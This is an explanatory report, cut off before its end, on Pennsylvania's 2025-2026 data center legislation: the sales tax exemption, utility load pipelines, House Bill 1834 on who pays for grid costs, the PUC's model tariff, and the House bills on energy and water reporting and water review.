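# Pennsylvania's data center bills and the campaign for a three-year moratorium, 2025 to 2026

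## How data centers came to Pennsylvania, and who can approve or stop them

A data center is a building full of computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Pennsylvania has had them for decades. In 2025 technology companies and property developers began to propose much larger ones, many of them to run artificial intelligence (AI), and residents of the affected towns objected to the noise, the water use and the prospect of higher electric bills. By spring 2026 the dispute had reached the state legislature. The House of Representatives passed bills that would make data centers report their energy and water use and pay the costs they cause. Organizers from 15 community groups wanted more, and on April 22, 2026, they marched on the capitol in Harrisburg to demand a three-year moratorium, a legal halt on approving or building new data centers.

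### How much electricity a site uses

Pennsylvania's bills and orders mostly sort data centers by peak demand in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, so a 100 MW site running at full power for one hour uses 100 megawatt-hours. An American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 1.2 kilowatts. The governor's permit rules of August 2026 apply to sites above 25 MW, and a site drawing 25 MW uses as much electricity as about 20,000 households. A 100 MW site matches about 80,000 households, and a 1,000 MW site (1 gigawatt, or GW) matches about 800,000, more than Philadelphia has. These figures are upper bounds because few sites run at their peak all year.

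Cleanview's *Data centers in Pennsylvania* tracks eight campuses in the state that developers plan to build at 1 GW or more. Axios's *Pa. data center development powering through rising concerns* (2025) described one project whose on-site gas plant would generate enough electricity for 5.7 million homes, which is more than the number of households in Pennsylvania.

AI is the reason for the jump in size. An older data center stores files, runs websites and processes payments. Training a large AI model uses tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and answering users' requests afterwards uses many more. One of those chips can draw about a kilowatt, close to the average for a household, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Removing that heat takes more electricity and often water. The research firm Wood Mackenzie, cited in WHYY's *Pa. data centers*, expects electricity use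 by American data centers to nearly double in five years.

### From a capped refund to $90 billion

Pennsylvania offered data centers tax breaks well before the AI boom. From 2016 it refunded sales tax on their equipment, up to $7 million a year for the whole program. In 2021 the legislature replaced the refund with an uncapped exemption from the 6% tax. Republican Representative Donna Oberlander sponsored the idea, and Tom Wolf, then the Democratic governor, said he had helped develop it. Wolf argued that Pennsylvania was well suited to data centers because it generates so much electricity. WITF (2021) reported that a company had to invest between $75 million and $100 million in the host county over four years, or the state could reclaim the tax. The exemption took effect on January 1, 2022, for equipment in centers that the Department of Revenue certifies.

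Lewis, in *2021/22 Tax Code Summary*, a budget analysis for the House Appropriations Committee, estimated that the exemption would cost the state $14.0 million in its first budget year and $41.3 million in its second. But the exemption has no cap, so the loss grows with the price of the equipment, and the state gives up $60 million on every $1 billion of servers. By May 2026, Swift (2026) was reporting state projections of $155 million for the current fiscal year and more than $500 million a year by 2030-31. Data centers do not have to disclose what they spend, as Huangpu (2026) notes in *Pa. election 2026*, so no one outside the companies knows the true loss. Both chambers later voted to repeal the exemption, in separate bills.

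On June 9, 2025, Amazon announced plans to spend at least $20 billion on data center campuses in Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office promised at least 1,250 permanent jobs, or about $16 million of investment per job. Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, called it the largest private investment in the state's history and offered the projects faster permitting. The first two sites are in Falls Township, Bucks County, on the grounds of a former steel plant, and in Salem Township, Luzerne County, next to the Susquehanna nuclear power station. Federal regulators were already scrutinizing an arrangement to connect the Salem Township data center more or less directly to the nuclear plant, as Levy wrote in *Amazon's $20 billion bet on new Pennsylvania data centers is sparking concern* (2025).

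A month later U.S. Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican, hosted a summit in Pittsburgh at which companies announced $90 billion of private investment. The total included power plants and job training, though it is often cited as the figure for data centers alone. Shapiro attended, and leading politicians of both parties were then competing to welcome the industry. Stacy Garrity, the state treasurer and later Shapiro's Republican opponent for governor, praised the Amazon deal and in August complained that Ohio had more than twice as many data centers as Pennsylvania.

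Emilia Doda, who grew up near Scranton, built a public map of Pennsylvania's planned data centers after reading about one proposed across from her childhood home (Johansson, *Map shows growing number of data centers planned across Pennsylvania*, 2025). In November 2025 the independent monitor of the regional power grid said the grid could not handle more large data centers and urged federal regulators to block them. Soon after, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a national moratorium.

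### Proposed, permitted and operating

Counts of Pennsylvania's data centers vary by source. An industry directory listed over 100 in December 2025, up from 79 in April. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that Doda's map showed 52 active sites and 53 proposed ones in March 2026. Most of the active sites long predate the current dispute and are much smaller than the newer projects.

On August 18, 2026, the Pennsylvania Governor's Office published its own breakdown of data center proposals in *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026). It put the total at more than 100, based on public databases much like Doda's. Developers had discussed permits with the state Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) for 58 proposals and had applied for at least one permit for 15. Five proposals had every permit needed for their first phase of construction. *Executive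 Order 2026-05* (2026), which Shapiro signed the same day, puts the number with applications at 20. The figure is for "facilities" in the order and "projects" in the press release, so a few projects with several buildings could account for the gap.

Most proposals had not reached the permitting stage, but more kept coming. By November, DEP said "about 25" projects were in permitting, and Marcellus Drilling News, in *PA DEP's "About 25" Data Centers* (2026), found 27 in the data behind the department's public map.

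In August, the state counted no AI data centers in operation. But Oladimeji, in *PPL's Advanced-Stage Data Center Pipeline Reaches 31.8GW* (2026), reports that PPL, the utility for much of central and eastern Pennsylvania, said two data centers under construction began taking electricity between April and June. These statements can both be true, because a half-built site draws power for construction and testing before it does any computing, and the state may not class both sites as AI data centers. The state's count therefore shows little about how close the nearest AI data centers were to operating.

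### Why PPL's pipeline is not a forecast

In May 2026 PPL told investors that its "advanced stage" data center pipeline through 2034 had reached 28.3 GW. The company sold about 37,100 gigawatt-hours in Pennsylvania in 2025, an average of 4.2 GW around the clock. Taken at face value, the pipeline would add between six and seven times that, though this somewhat overstates the ratio because it compares peak demand with an average. PJM, which runs the wholesale power market and high-voltage grid for Pennsylvania and all or part of a dozen other states and Washington, D.C., projected in 2025 that summer peak demand across its region would grow by 74 GW by 2045. PPL's pipeline alone would account for more than a third of that growth, eleven years before the forecast's end date.

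Utility Dive explains that developers of "advanced stage" projects have signed agreements with PPL and will pay for its project-related work even if the projects go no further. This is a firmer commitment than developers in PPL's wider queue (60 GW in mid-2025) had made, but it does not oblige them to build. A developer that withdraws loses its fees, which are small next to the billions a campus costs. Only about 5 GW of the 28.3 GW was under construction in May. In August PPL reported 31.8 GW at this stage, of which 11 GW had signed contracts for electric service and 6.5 GW was under construction.

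Utility Dive reported that in mid-2025 PPL had 14 GW of data center projects in advanced stages and expected data centers to use 800 MW in 2026. By May 2026, the total in advanced stages had doubled, but PPL had cut its 2026 forecast to 600 MW. The boom had not shown up in PPL's Pennsylvania sales either, which, adjusted for weather, rose 0.5% in 2025 and fell 0.2% in the first quarter of 2026.

Demand can also be double counted, because a developer can ask several utilities for power, wait for the best offer and build only once. State Senators Gene Yaw, a Republican, and Nick Miller, a Democrat, raised the problem in an October 2025 memo quoted by ESG Dive. They wrote that one Pennsylvania utility was projecting load growth of over 200% in nine years, while the next highest projection was 11%. In his order, Shapiro describes most data center proposals in the state as speculative, with no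 identified end user.

PPL disagrees. In February 2026, when the pipeline stood at 25.2 GW, chief executive Vincent Sorgi told analysts that all of it had "a high probability of completion", according to Utility Dive. He has some evidence for this, since PPL has contracts with Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave and other established companies, and 1.5 GW more was under construction in August than in May. But a regulated utility earns its return on what it builds, so PPL also has a financial reason to believe its customers. On the February call, it raised its four-year spending plan by about $3 billion. DiGangi reported in *PPL increases capital plan to $25B with proposed Kentucky gas plant* (2026) that the pipeline reached 35.3 GW in November.

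Some of the proposed capacity will certainly be built, and the gigawatts already under construction are the safest guide to how much. Data centers that are never built can still raise electricity bills, because utilities may count them in the load forecasts they send to PJM, which uses those forecasts to decide how much generating capacity to secure for future years.

### Who decides what

A data center developer in Pennsylvania needs land use approval from a municipality, environmental permits from the state, and electricity from a utility or its own power plant. Different bodies govern each of these, so no single office approves or rejects a data center.

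Townships, boroughs and cities control zoning, the rules on what an owner may build where, under a 1968 state law called the Municipalities Planning Code. They have only the powers that the legislature has given them. *PA Moves to Restrict Data Centers*, a post by Cummins on a Duquesne University law school blog, explains that a municipality may not deny a permit for a business that its ordinance neither regulates nor prohibits. A township whose ordinance does not mention data centers is therefore in a weak position when an application arrives.

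Commissioners in Hampden Township, Cumberland County, voted 5-0 against a draft ordinance that would have allowed data centers in industrial and office park districts at least 200 feet from any occupied home. Many residents had opposed the draft. But by Cummins' account of the law, rejecting such rules does not keep data centers out. Hampden later adopted an ordinance with conditions on energy and the environment. A total ban is also risky, because Pennsylvania courts can strike down zoning that excludes a lawful use from an entire municipality.

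*DEP's Oversight of Data Center Development* explains that DEP issues permits for specific activities at data centers, as it would for any large development: stormwater and erosion control, sewage planning, water withdrawals and discharges, storage tanks, and air pollution. The air rules apply to backup generators, and the tank rules apply to the fuel stored for them. DEP does not judge whether a data center is a good idea, and it has little ground to refuse an application that meets the legal standard. It can, however, take longer over the review or set the order in which approvals must come, and Shapiro's August order relies largely on those two powers.

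The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (PUC) approves what utilities charge retail customers. Each utility files tariffs, which set prices and conditions for each class of customer, and the PUC can approve a separate tariff for very large users. A tariff can require a data center to pay for the substation it needs, or to put down a deposit in case it never opens. The PUC has no authority over where a data center is built.

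Pennsylvania has little authority over wholesale power. PJM runs the auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years and plans the high-voltage lines, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. But the state can influence how wholesale charges are divided among Pennsylvania customers. Power Magazine, in *Shapiro Sets Binding GRID Requirements in Pennsylvania, Targets Data Center Power Costs* (2026), notes that under PJM's plan for emergency purchases of new capacity, local utilities and state regulators would decide which customers pay.

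The governor can recruit companies, direct state agencies and coordinate their work. Shapiro's Fast Track program, which helps large projects through state permitting, at one time included nine data center projects. Only the legislature, however, can rewrite the planning code or the tax law.

### A divided legislature

In the November 2024 election, Democrats kept the state House by 102 seats to 101, and Republicans kept the Senate. With the legislature split and Shapiro, a Democrat, as governor, every data center bill of the 2025-26 session needed votes, or at least consent, from both parties to become law.

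A bill begins in a committee of the sponsor's chamber. If the committee sends it on, the full chamber must consider it on three separate days, and the Appropriations Committee usually reviews its cost during that process. To pass, it needs a majority of all the seats, 102 in the House or 26 in the Senate. The other chamber then repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the first chamber has to agree to the changes. The governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

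The 2021 tax exemption followed this route. According to Cast & Crew's *PA H 952, Enacted* (2022), a House member introduced the bill on March 17, 2021. The Finance Committee amended it and sent it to the floor on April 20, where the House gave it a first reading and set it aside the same day. The bill had its second reading on May 5 and then went to Appropriations. By the end of June it was law as part of the budget agreement, and it also made a tax on casino table games permanent and cut the fee for bad checks. Legislators in Harrisburg often finish their business this way. A measure that might wait for months on its own can become law within days once leaders attach it to something both parties need to pass.

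Most bills never get that far. Committee chairs and floor leaders choose what comes to a vote, so the Republican leaders of the Senate could stop a House bill without voting against it. They could also wait for the session to end on November 30, 2026, when any bill that had not passed both chambers would lapse and its sponsor would have to start over in January.

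## March 2026: House Bill 1834 and who pays for the power

On March 24, 2026, the Pennsylvania House voted 104-95 for House Bill 1834. The bill would direct the PUC to write binding rules for large data centers and forbid utilities from charging other customers for costs those data centers cause. Its sponsor, Democratic Representative Robert Matzie, told the House he had started from the premise that "nobody's electric bill should go up 1 cent" when a data center connects to the local system, according to City & State Pennsylvania's *PA House lawmakers approve data center regulation bill* (2026). That is hard to guarantee because a data center can raise other customers' bills in several ways, and Pennsylvania controls only some of them.

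### How a data center raises other customers' bills

To connect a large site, a utility may have to build a substation and run new lines to it. Utilities normally recover these costs, plus a return for their shareholders, from all their customers over several decades. Matzie made this point in MyChesCo's *Will Data Centers Raise Your Electric Bill?* and argued that data centers should be the exception. Sharing the costs works well enough when the new customers are houses and shops that each add a little cost and a little revenue, but less well when one customer needs tens of millions of dollars of equipment. Charging other customers for costs a data center caused is called cost shifting.

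A data center can also reduce what other customers pay for existing lines and substations, because it contributes to them too. For that to happen, it has to cover the cost of its own connection and stay long enough. If a developer cancels after the utility has built the substation, or a site closes early, the utility is left with what regulators call a stranded cost, which it still has to recover from someone.

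Data centers also add to the cost of the high-voltage network. When PJM finds that growing demand will overload a line, it plans an upgrade and divides the cost among utilities under federally approved rules, and the utilities pass their shares on to customers. Several data centers and some ordinary growth may have contributed to the overload. Zimmerman (2026), in *Pennsylvania regulators move to protect utility customers from data center costs*, writes for the Environmental Defense Fund that working out which customer triggered an upgrade can be technically complex. Much of the discussion takes place in PJM subcommittees that most consumer advocates lack the resources to follow.

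The largest effect so far has come through PJM's auctions for future generating capacity. For the year beginning in June 2024, the capacity price in much of PJM's territory was $28.92 per megawatt per day. The next three auctions, all held before the House vote, set prices of $269.92, $329.17 and $333.44. The last two prices were at a temporary cap that PJM had agreed with Governor Shapiro. The most recent auction, in December 2025, still left PJM short of the reserves it wanted.

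Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributed $6.5 billion, or 40%, of the December auction's $16.4 billion cost to existing and forecast data centers. Across the three auctions, it attributed about $23 billion to them, close to half the total. For a household that draws 3 kilowatts when the system peaks, a price of $333.44 means a cost of roughly $365 a year, compared with $32 at $28.92. By the monitor's estimate, data centers account for about $146 of the $365.

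Capacity costs are also the hardest to assign, because everyone in the auction pays the same price. Suppose households and businesses need 100 units of capacity at $100 a unit, so they pay $10,000. A data center then adds 10 units of demand, PJM has to accept a more expensive power plant, and the price rises to $150. The data center pays the full $1,500 for its own 10 units, but the other customers now pay $15,000 for the same 100 units, an increase of $5,000. Charging the data center for everything it uses doesn't remove that increase.

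### The PUC's model tariff

The PUC began work on these problems before Matzie introduced his bill. It held a hearing in April 2025, published a draft model tariff for large customers that November, and adopted the final version on April 30, 2026, five weeks after the House vote. The model is a template that each utility can copy into its own tariff.

K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers* (2026) explains that the model tariff applies to new customers, and to new demand from existing ones, at 50 MW or more for a single customer or 100 MW for a group of customers close together. Utilities may also apply it to smaller customers. A site cannot avoid the threshold by building its own power plant, because the PUC counts total demand before subtracting on-site generation.

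Under the central "but for" test, a new customer pays the full cost of any grid upgrade that would not have been needed without it, even if others benefit. The only exception is work already included in a long-term improvement plan that the PUC approved for the utility. The customer pays up front, so no one has to cover the utility's financing costs, which Zimmerman compares to a 7% to 8% interest rate. Zimmerman says Pennsylvania may be the first state to direct large customers to pay this way.

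Other terms deal with customers who leave early or use less power than they asked for:

- The contract runs for at least five years, starting after a period of three to five years in which the site builds up to full demand.
- Each month the customer pays for at least 80% of the capacity it reserved, whether or not it uses it.
- The customer posts collateral covering the full cost of the connection and upgrades. The utility can release some of it as the project meets its milestones.
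- After the initial term, a customer can cut its reserved capacity by up to 20% without a fee if it gives four years' notice. For a larger cut or an early exit, it pays either the unrecovered cost of the equipment or the minimum charges left on the contract, whichever is greater.

Large customers would also pay between $250,000 and $1 million a year toward utilities' programs for low-income households. Zimmerman notes that this changes who funds those programs without adding to their total budget.

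The 50 MW threshold was a compromise. Pennsylvania PUC's final order, *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026), records that the state's Office of Consumer Advocate wanted 25 MW for the larger utilities, while PPL and FirstEnergy wanted at least 200 MW if the PUC set a number at all. The two utilities worried that a lower threshold would cover factories. PPL also argued that the risk of stranded costs is different in states such as Indiana, where utilities must build power plants as well as wires for new customers. Amazon and Google generally supported 50 MW. The PUC kept it, reasoning that a higher number might miss customers who strain the grid.

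The PUC's model tariff is nonbinding guidance. Each utility can adopt it, change it or ignore it, and the PUC will rule on each proposal separately. The model still matters because a utility that files something much weaker now knows what the commissioners think. The PUC left some of the hardest questions for those later cases, including how to split the cost of an upgrade shared by several customers and how to settle disputes over the split.

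WHYY reported that a proposed settlement of one utility's rate case in early 2026 already included terms to shield residential customers from data center costs. Similar protections are spreading elsewhere. State regulators approved 29 tariffs for large customers in 2025, more than twice as many as in the previous seven years combined, according to industry figures cited by Utility Dive.

### What House Bill 1834 would require

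House Bill 1834 overlaps heavily with the model tariff, but it would have the force of law, so utilities could no longer decline to adopt the protections. It covers data centers with a peak demand of 25 MW or more, half the PUC's threshold. Huangpu reports in *What's next for data centers in Pa.?* that most of the newly proposed sites are between 100 MW and 1,000 MW, so the lower threshold matters less than the legal requirement.

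The bill began as a five-page text in September 2025 and grew considerably. Its full title, as listed on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, now covers contract review, disclosure, backup generators, curtailment, clean energy and penalties. The bill leaves many of the details to the PUC, which would write temporary rules and then permanent ones.

**Infrastructure.** Data centers would pay for the equipment that serves them. The PUC's rules would also have to make them responsible for the regional transmission, network upgrades, reliability costs and emergency PJM capacity purchases that they cause. The state has room to act on emergency purchases because PJM's plan lets Pennsylvania's regulators and utilities decide who pays for them.

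**Deposits and exit fees.** Data centers would post security before the utility builds and pay a fee if they leave early. Klehr Harrison's *State House Approves Commonwealth's First Major Data Center Regulatory Framework* (2026), a summary by a law firm that works for data center developers, also lists letters of credit, minimum service terms and schedules for increasing demand. The summary gives a clean energy figure from an earlier draft, so some of its other details may also predate the final amendments.

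The bill would ban utilities from recovering data center costs from other customers. The PUC would review utilities' contracts with data centers and check all rates for data center costs passed on to other customers. This ban is the largest legal difference from the model tariff, which protects other customers as long as the deposits and fees are big enough. Under the ban, the utility would presumably absorb any shortfall, so it would have a strong reason to ask for enough security at the start.

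House Bill 1834 would require data centers, in an emergency, to cut their use of grid power or switch to their own backup supply before the utility cut off homes and small businesses. It would also set standards for backup generators, which usually burn diesel. These provisions work against each other, because data centers that leave the grid more often will run their generators more.

**Clean energy.** Data centers would have to get 10% of their electricity from clean sources in 2027, 14.5% in 2030 and 32% in 2035. This requirement changed twice before the bill reached the floor. The original bill required 25% renewable energy, Regan (2026) writes in *Data Center 2026 Legislative Debrief*. A committee amendment then added nuclear power. Her organization, the environmental group PennFuture, opposed the change because existing reactors already supply about a third of Pennsylvania's electricity.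 PennFuture dropped its opposition after Representative Elizabeth Fiedler, the Democratic chair of the House Energy Committee, limited the requirement to new "clean firm" sources in Pennsylvania. Firm power is available when needed, such as nuclear, geothermal, or wind and solar paired with storage.

Matzie told the House that the clean energy provisions were "easily met" and that nuclear plants already supply 40% of the state's power. But those plants help little if only new or additional generation counts, and few developers can finish a new clean power plant by 2027. Many data centers would probably choose the alternative of paying into a state fund for clean energy and efficiency projects. PA Environment Daily's *PA House Passes Bill To Authorize Public Utility Commission To Regulate A.I* (2026) quotes the Pennsylvania Environmental Council describing this option as flexibility for cases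 where clean sources are not readily available.

**Energy assistance.** Data centers would pay into a new account that supplements the Low-Income Home Energy Assistance Program (LIHEAP), which helps about 300,000 Pennsylvania households with heating in a typical year. The money could also pay for help with summer cooling. The September 2025 version, as summarized in BillTrack50's *PA HB1834*, set the payments at $250,000 to $500,000 a year for each data center, depending on peak demand. Even the higher amount is less than $2 per household in the program, so the account would need payments from dozens of sites to make much difference. Unlike the PUC's model tariff, it would add to the total assistance available.

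### An illustrative 300 MW site

A data center with a peak demand of 300 MW that runs at 80% of its peak on average would use about 2.1 million megawatt-hours a year (300 × 0.8 × 8,760 hours). Its clean energy requirement under the bill would be about 210,000 megawatt-hours at 10% and 673,000 at 32%. To meet the 32% requirement with solar, a developer would need about 384 MW of panels running at 20% of their maximum output on average, plus the batteries to make that power "firm".

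Suppose the utility spends $60 million on grid equipment for the site and recovers the money in equal parts over 30 years, but the data center closes after three years and no other customer takes over the connection.

Without a special contract or House Bill 1834, the utility has recovered $6 million by the time the site closes. The data center's owner owes nothing more, and the other $54 million stays in the utility's rates. If the utility has a million customers, each pays $2 a year for the next 27 years, plus a return on the unpaid balance that would add about $4 in the first year and less each year after.

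If the utility has adopted the model tariff, the data center paid the $60 million before construction, and the other customers owe nothing for the equipment. The owner would also owe an exit fee. If those three years were the period for building up demand, all five years of the contract remain, each with a minimum charge based on 240 MW. At a hypothetical price of $5 per kilowatt per month, the minimum charges for the five years total $72 million.

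With House Bill 1834 in force, the result for other customers would be the same whether or not the utility wanted to protect them. The PUC's rules would determine whether the data center paid up front, or posted security and paid the remaining $54 million when it left. If the owner went bankrupt and the security fell short, the ban would keep the shortfall off other customers' bills.

The loss in the first case is about $6 per customer in its first year, which would be a real problem for a utility with ten such sites. But it is small next to the roughly $146 a year that the same household might pay because of data centers' effect on capacity prices.

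### Costs outside Pennsylvania's reach

The state's legal authority is strongest over local wires and utilities' contracts with their customers. The PUC ordinarily regulates deposits, exit fees, minimum charges and payments for substations.

High-voltage upgrades are harder because they come under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). On May 27, 2026, the Energy Association of Pennsylvania, the utilities' trade group, asked the PUC to reconsider its model tariff, arguing that a "but for" test for transmission upgrades, with payment up front, intruded on FERC's jurisdiction. It made similar arguments against letting data centers build upgrades themselves and against fining utilities for slow connection studies.

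The association withdrew the petition five days later. No one objected, and on July 16 the PUC closed the case in a second order, also titled *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026). The commissioners never ruled on the argument, and the utilities reserved the right to make it again. They could also use it against rules written under House Bill 1834, and a binding rule would give them more reason to sue than a guideline does.

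Pennsylvania has little control over capacity prices because the auction is regional. A data center in Virginia can raise the price in Pittsburgh, and Pennsylvania cannot bill that data center or set the price. Sean O'Leary of the Ohio River Valley Institute, a research group, told PA Environment Daily that the House bill does a good job on costs directly attributable to data centers but does not fully protect customers from indirect ones, such as capacity costs, higher fuel prices and utility costs recovered through charges per unit of electricity. The Sierra Club's *PA House Approves Protections for Consumers, Environment in First Step* (2026), which supports the bill, also says it does not yet match the scale of the issue.

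A few provisions of the bill could still indirectly reduce the price of capacity, the largest cost. One reason to make data centers bring their own power plants is that new plants add supply. Curtailment, one of the provisions the industry most dislikes, could help sooner. If a data center reliably stops drawing from the grid when demand peaks, PJM may need less capacity to serve it, though only if PJM's forecasts reflect that. Zimmerman calls interruptible service one of the most effective tools for limiting near-term grid costs and criticizes the PUC for doing little with it in the model tariff.

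### The industry's case against the bill

The Data Center Coalition (2025), whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, opposed House Bill 1834 from its first hearing. Dan Diorio, the coalition's vice president for state policy, told WHYY that data centers should and will pay for the transmission lines, substations and power plants they need. But he objects that the bill applies only to data centers, when a steel mill with the same demand puts the same load on the grid. The coalition praised the PUC's model tariff for applying to all large customers.

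The Reason Foundation's *Pennsylvania House Bill 1834 would single out data centers* argues for one set of rules for all large power users. This position has considerable merit, because a substation costs the same whoever needs it, and a developer's risk of cancelling depends more on its finances than on its industry. The paper also notes that the PUC's chairman, Stephen DeFrank, had recommended shifting the bill's focus away from data centers.

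The sponsors respond that data centers are causing the problem. Pennsylvania has had large factories for more than a century and built its existing rules around them. No other industry is asking utilities for several hundred megawatts at a time on dozens of sites. Matzie argues that the usual practice of sharing costs should not extend to customers like these. Fiedler said the drafters had amended the bill twice in response to the state's consumer advocate and dozens of other groups.

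The broader alternative also has opponents. A February version of the bill covered all "large load users" of 25 MW or more, and the PA Chamber, the state's main business lobby, objected in *Last Week in the Legislature* that it included manufacturers. By March, the chamber was objecting in *Oppose HB 1834*, a memo by Brinton (2026), that the bill singled out one industry. It consistently argued that the legislature should leave the matter to the PUC, whose finished product was voluntary.

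The coalition objected most sharply to curtailment. "The internet can't shut off," Diorio said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania lawmakers make their first move to regulate data centers*. But the bill would let a data center switch to its own backup power, so its servers could keep running. Diorio made a stronger argument to WHYY, saying that mandatory interruptible service could push projects into neighboring states without solving the region's power shortage. A data center that moved from Pennsylvania to Ohio would still buy capacity in the same auction, so Pennsylvanians would lose the investment and still face much of the effect on prices. They would, however, avoid the risk of paying for its substation.

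Utilities only partly sided with the industry. PECO, which serves the Philadelphia area, said the bill would give legal support to its existing protections against stranded costs, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Democratic lawmakers push package of bills aiming to reduce energy costs*. But it opposed creating a separate rate class for data centers, saying this could lead to unintended costs for its other customers.

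Most House Republicans said the bill would drive away investment and do nothing to increase the supply of electricity. Representative David Rowe argued that the answer to high prices was more generation. Representative Craig Williams wanted the House to write Shapiro's proposed standards for developers into law instead, and faulted the bill for not requiring the largest data center companies to build power plants in Pennsylvania. Increasing supply would address capacity prices more directly than the bill's ban on cost shifting, because more supply would lower them. But new plants take years to build and would not protect anyone from paying for an abandoned substation.

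On March 23, the day before the final vote, the House rejected a Republican amendment from Martin Causer, 97-102, and another from the minority leader, Jesse Topper, 95-104. It adopted Fiedler's amendment, 102-97. Every Democrat and two Republicans, Kathleen Tomlinson and Joe Hogan, voted for the finished bill. Both Republicans represent competitive districts in Bucks County, where developers had proposed at least two data centers, and both were up for reelection in November. Topper voted no but said he expected the parties to agree on a final version. On March 31 the bill went to the Senate's Consumer Protection and Professional Licensure Committee, where it stalled.

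## April 2026: the House bills on energy and water reporting, water withdrawals and local zoning

House Bill 1834 dealt with the cost of power, and in April 2026 the House passed three bills on other complaints from towns facing data center proposals. House Bill 2150 would make data centers report their energy and water use every year, House Bill 2246 would have the state review the largest water users before construction, and House Bill 2151 would give municipalities a model zoning ordinance. Every Democrat who voted supported all three. The reporting bill, which would only require disclosure, got the most Republican votes, with 32, compared with 23 for the model ordinance and 15 for the water review.

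### An annual report to DEP

The House passed House Bill 2150 by a vote of 133 to 68 on April 13, according to the roll call in FastDemocracy's *HB 2150* (2026). Its sponsor, Democratic Representative Kyle Mullins of Lackawanna County, told the House that developers had proposed at least nine data centers in his district, six of them in one borough, according to WPSU's *Pa. state House passes two measures on data center regulation* (2026).

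The January draft of House Bill 2150 covered data centers of any size. The House Energy Committee amended it 26-0 in March and then approved it 14-12. The version that passed the House applies to sites with a peak demand of 10 MW or more, according to BillTrack50's *PA HB2150* (2026). The threshold in House Bill 1834 is 25 MW.

Each site would report to DEP by July 1 on the previous calendar year, starting in 2027. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) sets out the contents of the report in the January draft:

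- the site's name, address and purpose
- energy use by month and by source
- average hourly electricity use during peak load
- water use by month and by source, the highest daily demand, and whether the water went to cooling or something else
- steps taken to save energy or water
- steps taken to protect people and the environment from polluted water
- on-site power generation meant to reduce carbon emissions or strain on the grid, including future plans
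- the amount of waste heat produced, and any efforts to reuse it
- a forecast of the next year's energy and water demand, compared with the year just ended
- anything else DEP requires

The version the House passed kept the main items, including monthly use, sources, efficiency measures and the forecast. The monthly figures matter because an annual total would not show the summer peak in a site's cooling needs, which comes when streams tend to be low.

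DEP would work with the PUC on an annual public report about trends in data centers' consumption, their environmental effects and possible remedies. But the January draft let companies' proprietary information stay confidential and guaranteed the public only aggregated, anonymous data, so residents could learn how much water Pennsylvania's data centers use in total without learning how much a nearby one uses. Under a law passed this year, Utah will publish the water withdrawals of each large new data center, while letting operators keep details such as their plans for treating discharged water confidential.

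Robert Routh of the Natural Resources Defense Council said Pennsylvania lacks a systematic way to measure or anticipate the effects of data centers, according to the state House's *House Energy Committee advances two bills strengthening transparency and community protections*. The Sierra Club, PennFuture, Clean Water Action, the Pennsylvania Environmental Council and other conservation groups also supported the bill. Regan argues that policymakers work at a "significant deficit" because developers rarely share more than the law requires.

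The annual reports would fill only part of that gap. Only operating data centers would file them, so they would do little to show which proposals in utilities' load forecasts are real. The first reports would cover 2026, before most of the large AI sites open. Even so, this bill came closest to success, since the July budget included what House Democrats called "a very limited portion" of it.

### What $10,000 a day means to a data center

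A site that failed to report would owe $10,000 a day until it did. The money would go to the local electric utility's assistance program for low-income customers.

A full year of fines would come to $3.65 million. A 100 MW site running at 80% of its peak uses 700,800 megawatt-hours a year (100 × 0.8 × 8,760 hours), which would cost about $42 million at an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour. The fines would add about 9% to the site's power costs. Preparing the report would almost certainly cost much less than the fines.

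However, the fine is the same for every site, so it is a smaller burden for larger ones. At a 10 MW site with the same price and usage, the power bill would be $4.2 million, and a year of fines would nearly double it. At a 1,000 MW campus, a year of fines would equal less than 1% of the power bill. A company that badly wanted to keep its figures secret could afford the fines there, and residents most want to know about the largest sites. A fine that rose with peak demand would fix this.

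The PA Chamber thought the penalty was too high. In *Public Hearing on House Bill 2150 and House Bill 2151*, Brinton (2026) testified for the chamber that a company could miss the deadline because of a merger, a software change or an honest disagreement over what counts as proprietary. The fines would start at once, and a report 30 days late would cost the company $300,000 even if the site had harmed no one. A short grace period would address most of this objection without weakening the penalty for companies that refuse to report.

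### The industry's objections to disclosure

The Data Center Coalition opposed the bill partly because it thought the reports would help competitors. Dan Diorio told WHYY that "a lot of backwards math" is possible with energy and water figures. A rival who knew a site's monthly electricity use could estimate how much computing it does and might spot an expansion before the company announced it.

Brinton raised a related concern about security. Some data centers handle payments, hospital records or government work, and detailed usage figures could help an attacker work out what a building is for. Removing names offers little protection in an area with only a few sites. If a county has two data centers and the state publishes their combined water use, each owner can subtract its own figure to find the other's.

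These are reasonable arguments against publishing every site's monthly figures, but weaker ones against giving the figures to DEP, because the bill would let the state withhold proprietary information and publish only statewide totals. The more DEP withholds, though, the less the reports help the residents who asked for them. Utah's rule, which makes annual withdrawals public and keeps much of the rest confidential, looks like a workable compromise.

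The chamber also objected to sending the reports to DEP. Brinton warned that a regulator might later use the figures as grounds for enforcement, and proposed sending them instead to the state's Independent Fiscal Office, which analyzes budgets and has no permitting powers. That office could produce a good statewide summary, but DEP reviews permit applications and could use the reports to check whether a developer's estimates for a new site were realistic.

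Brinton added that most large operators already publish their energy and water use in sustainability reports. Those reports are largely voluntary, and companies choose what to include. House Bill 2150 would require the same monthly figures from every site above 10 MW, including those whose owners publish nothing.

The coalition and the chamber complained, as they had about House Bill 1834, that the bill singled out data centers. CNHI reported that Representative Martin Causer, the senior Republican on the Energy Committee, agreed and also objected to the PUC's involvement and the structure of the fines.

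### Reviewing water use before construction

House Bill 2246, sponsored by Democratic Representative Joe Webster of Montgomery County, would do more than require reporting. It passed 116-84 on April 27, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 2246* (2026). Republican Eric Davanzo, who had supported both bills passed two weeks earlier, voted against it.

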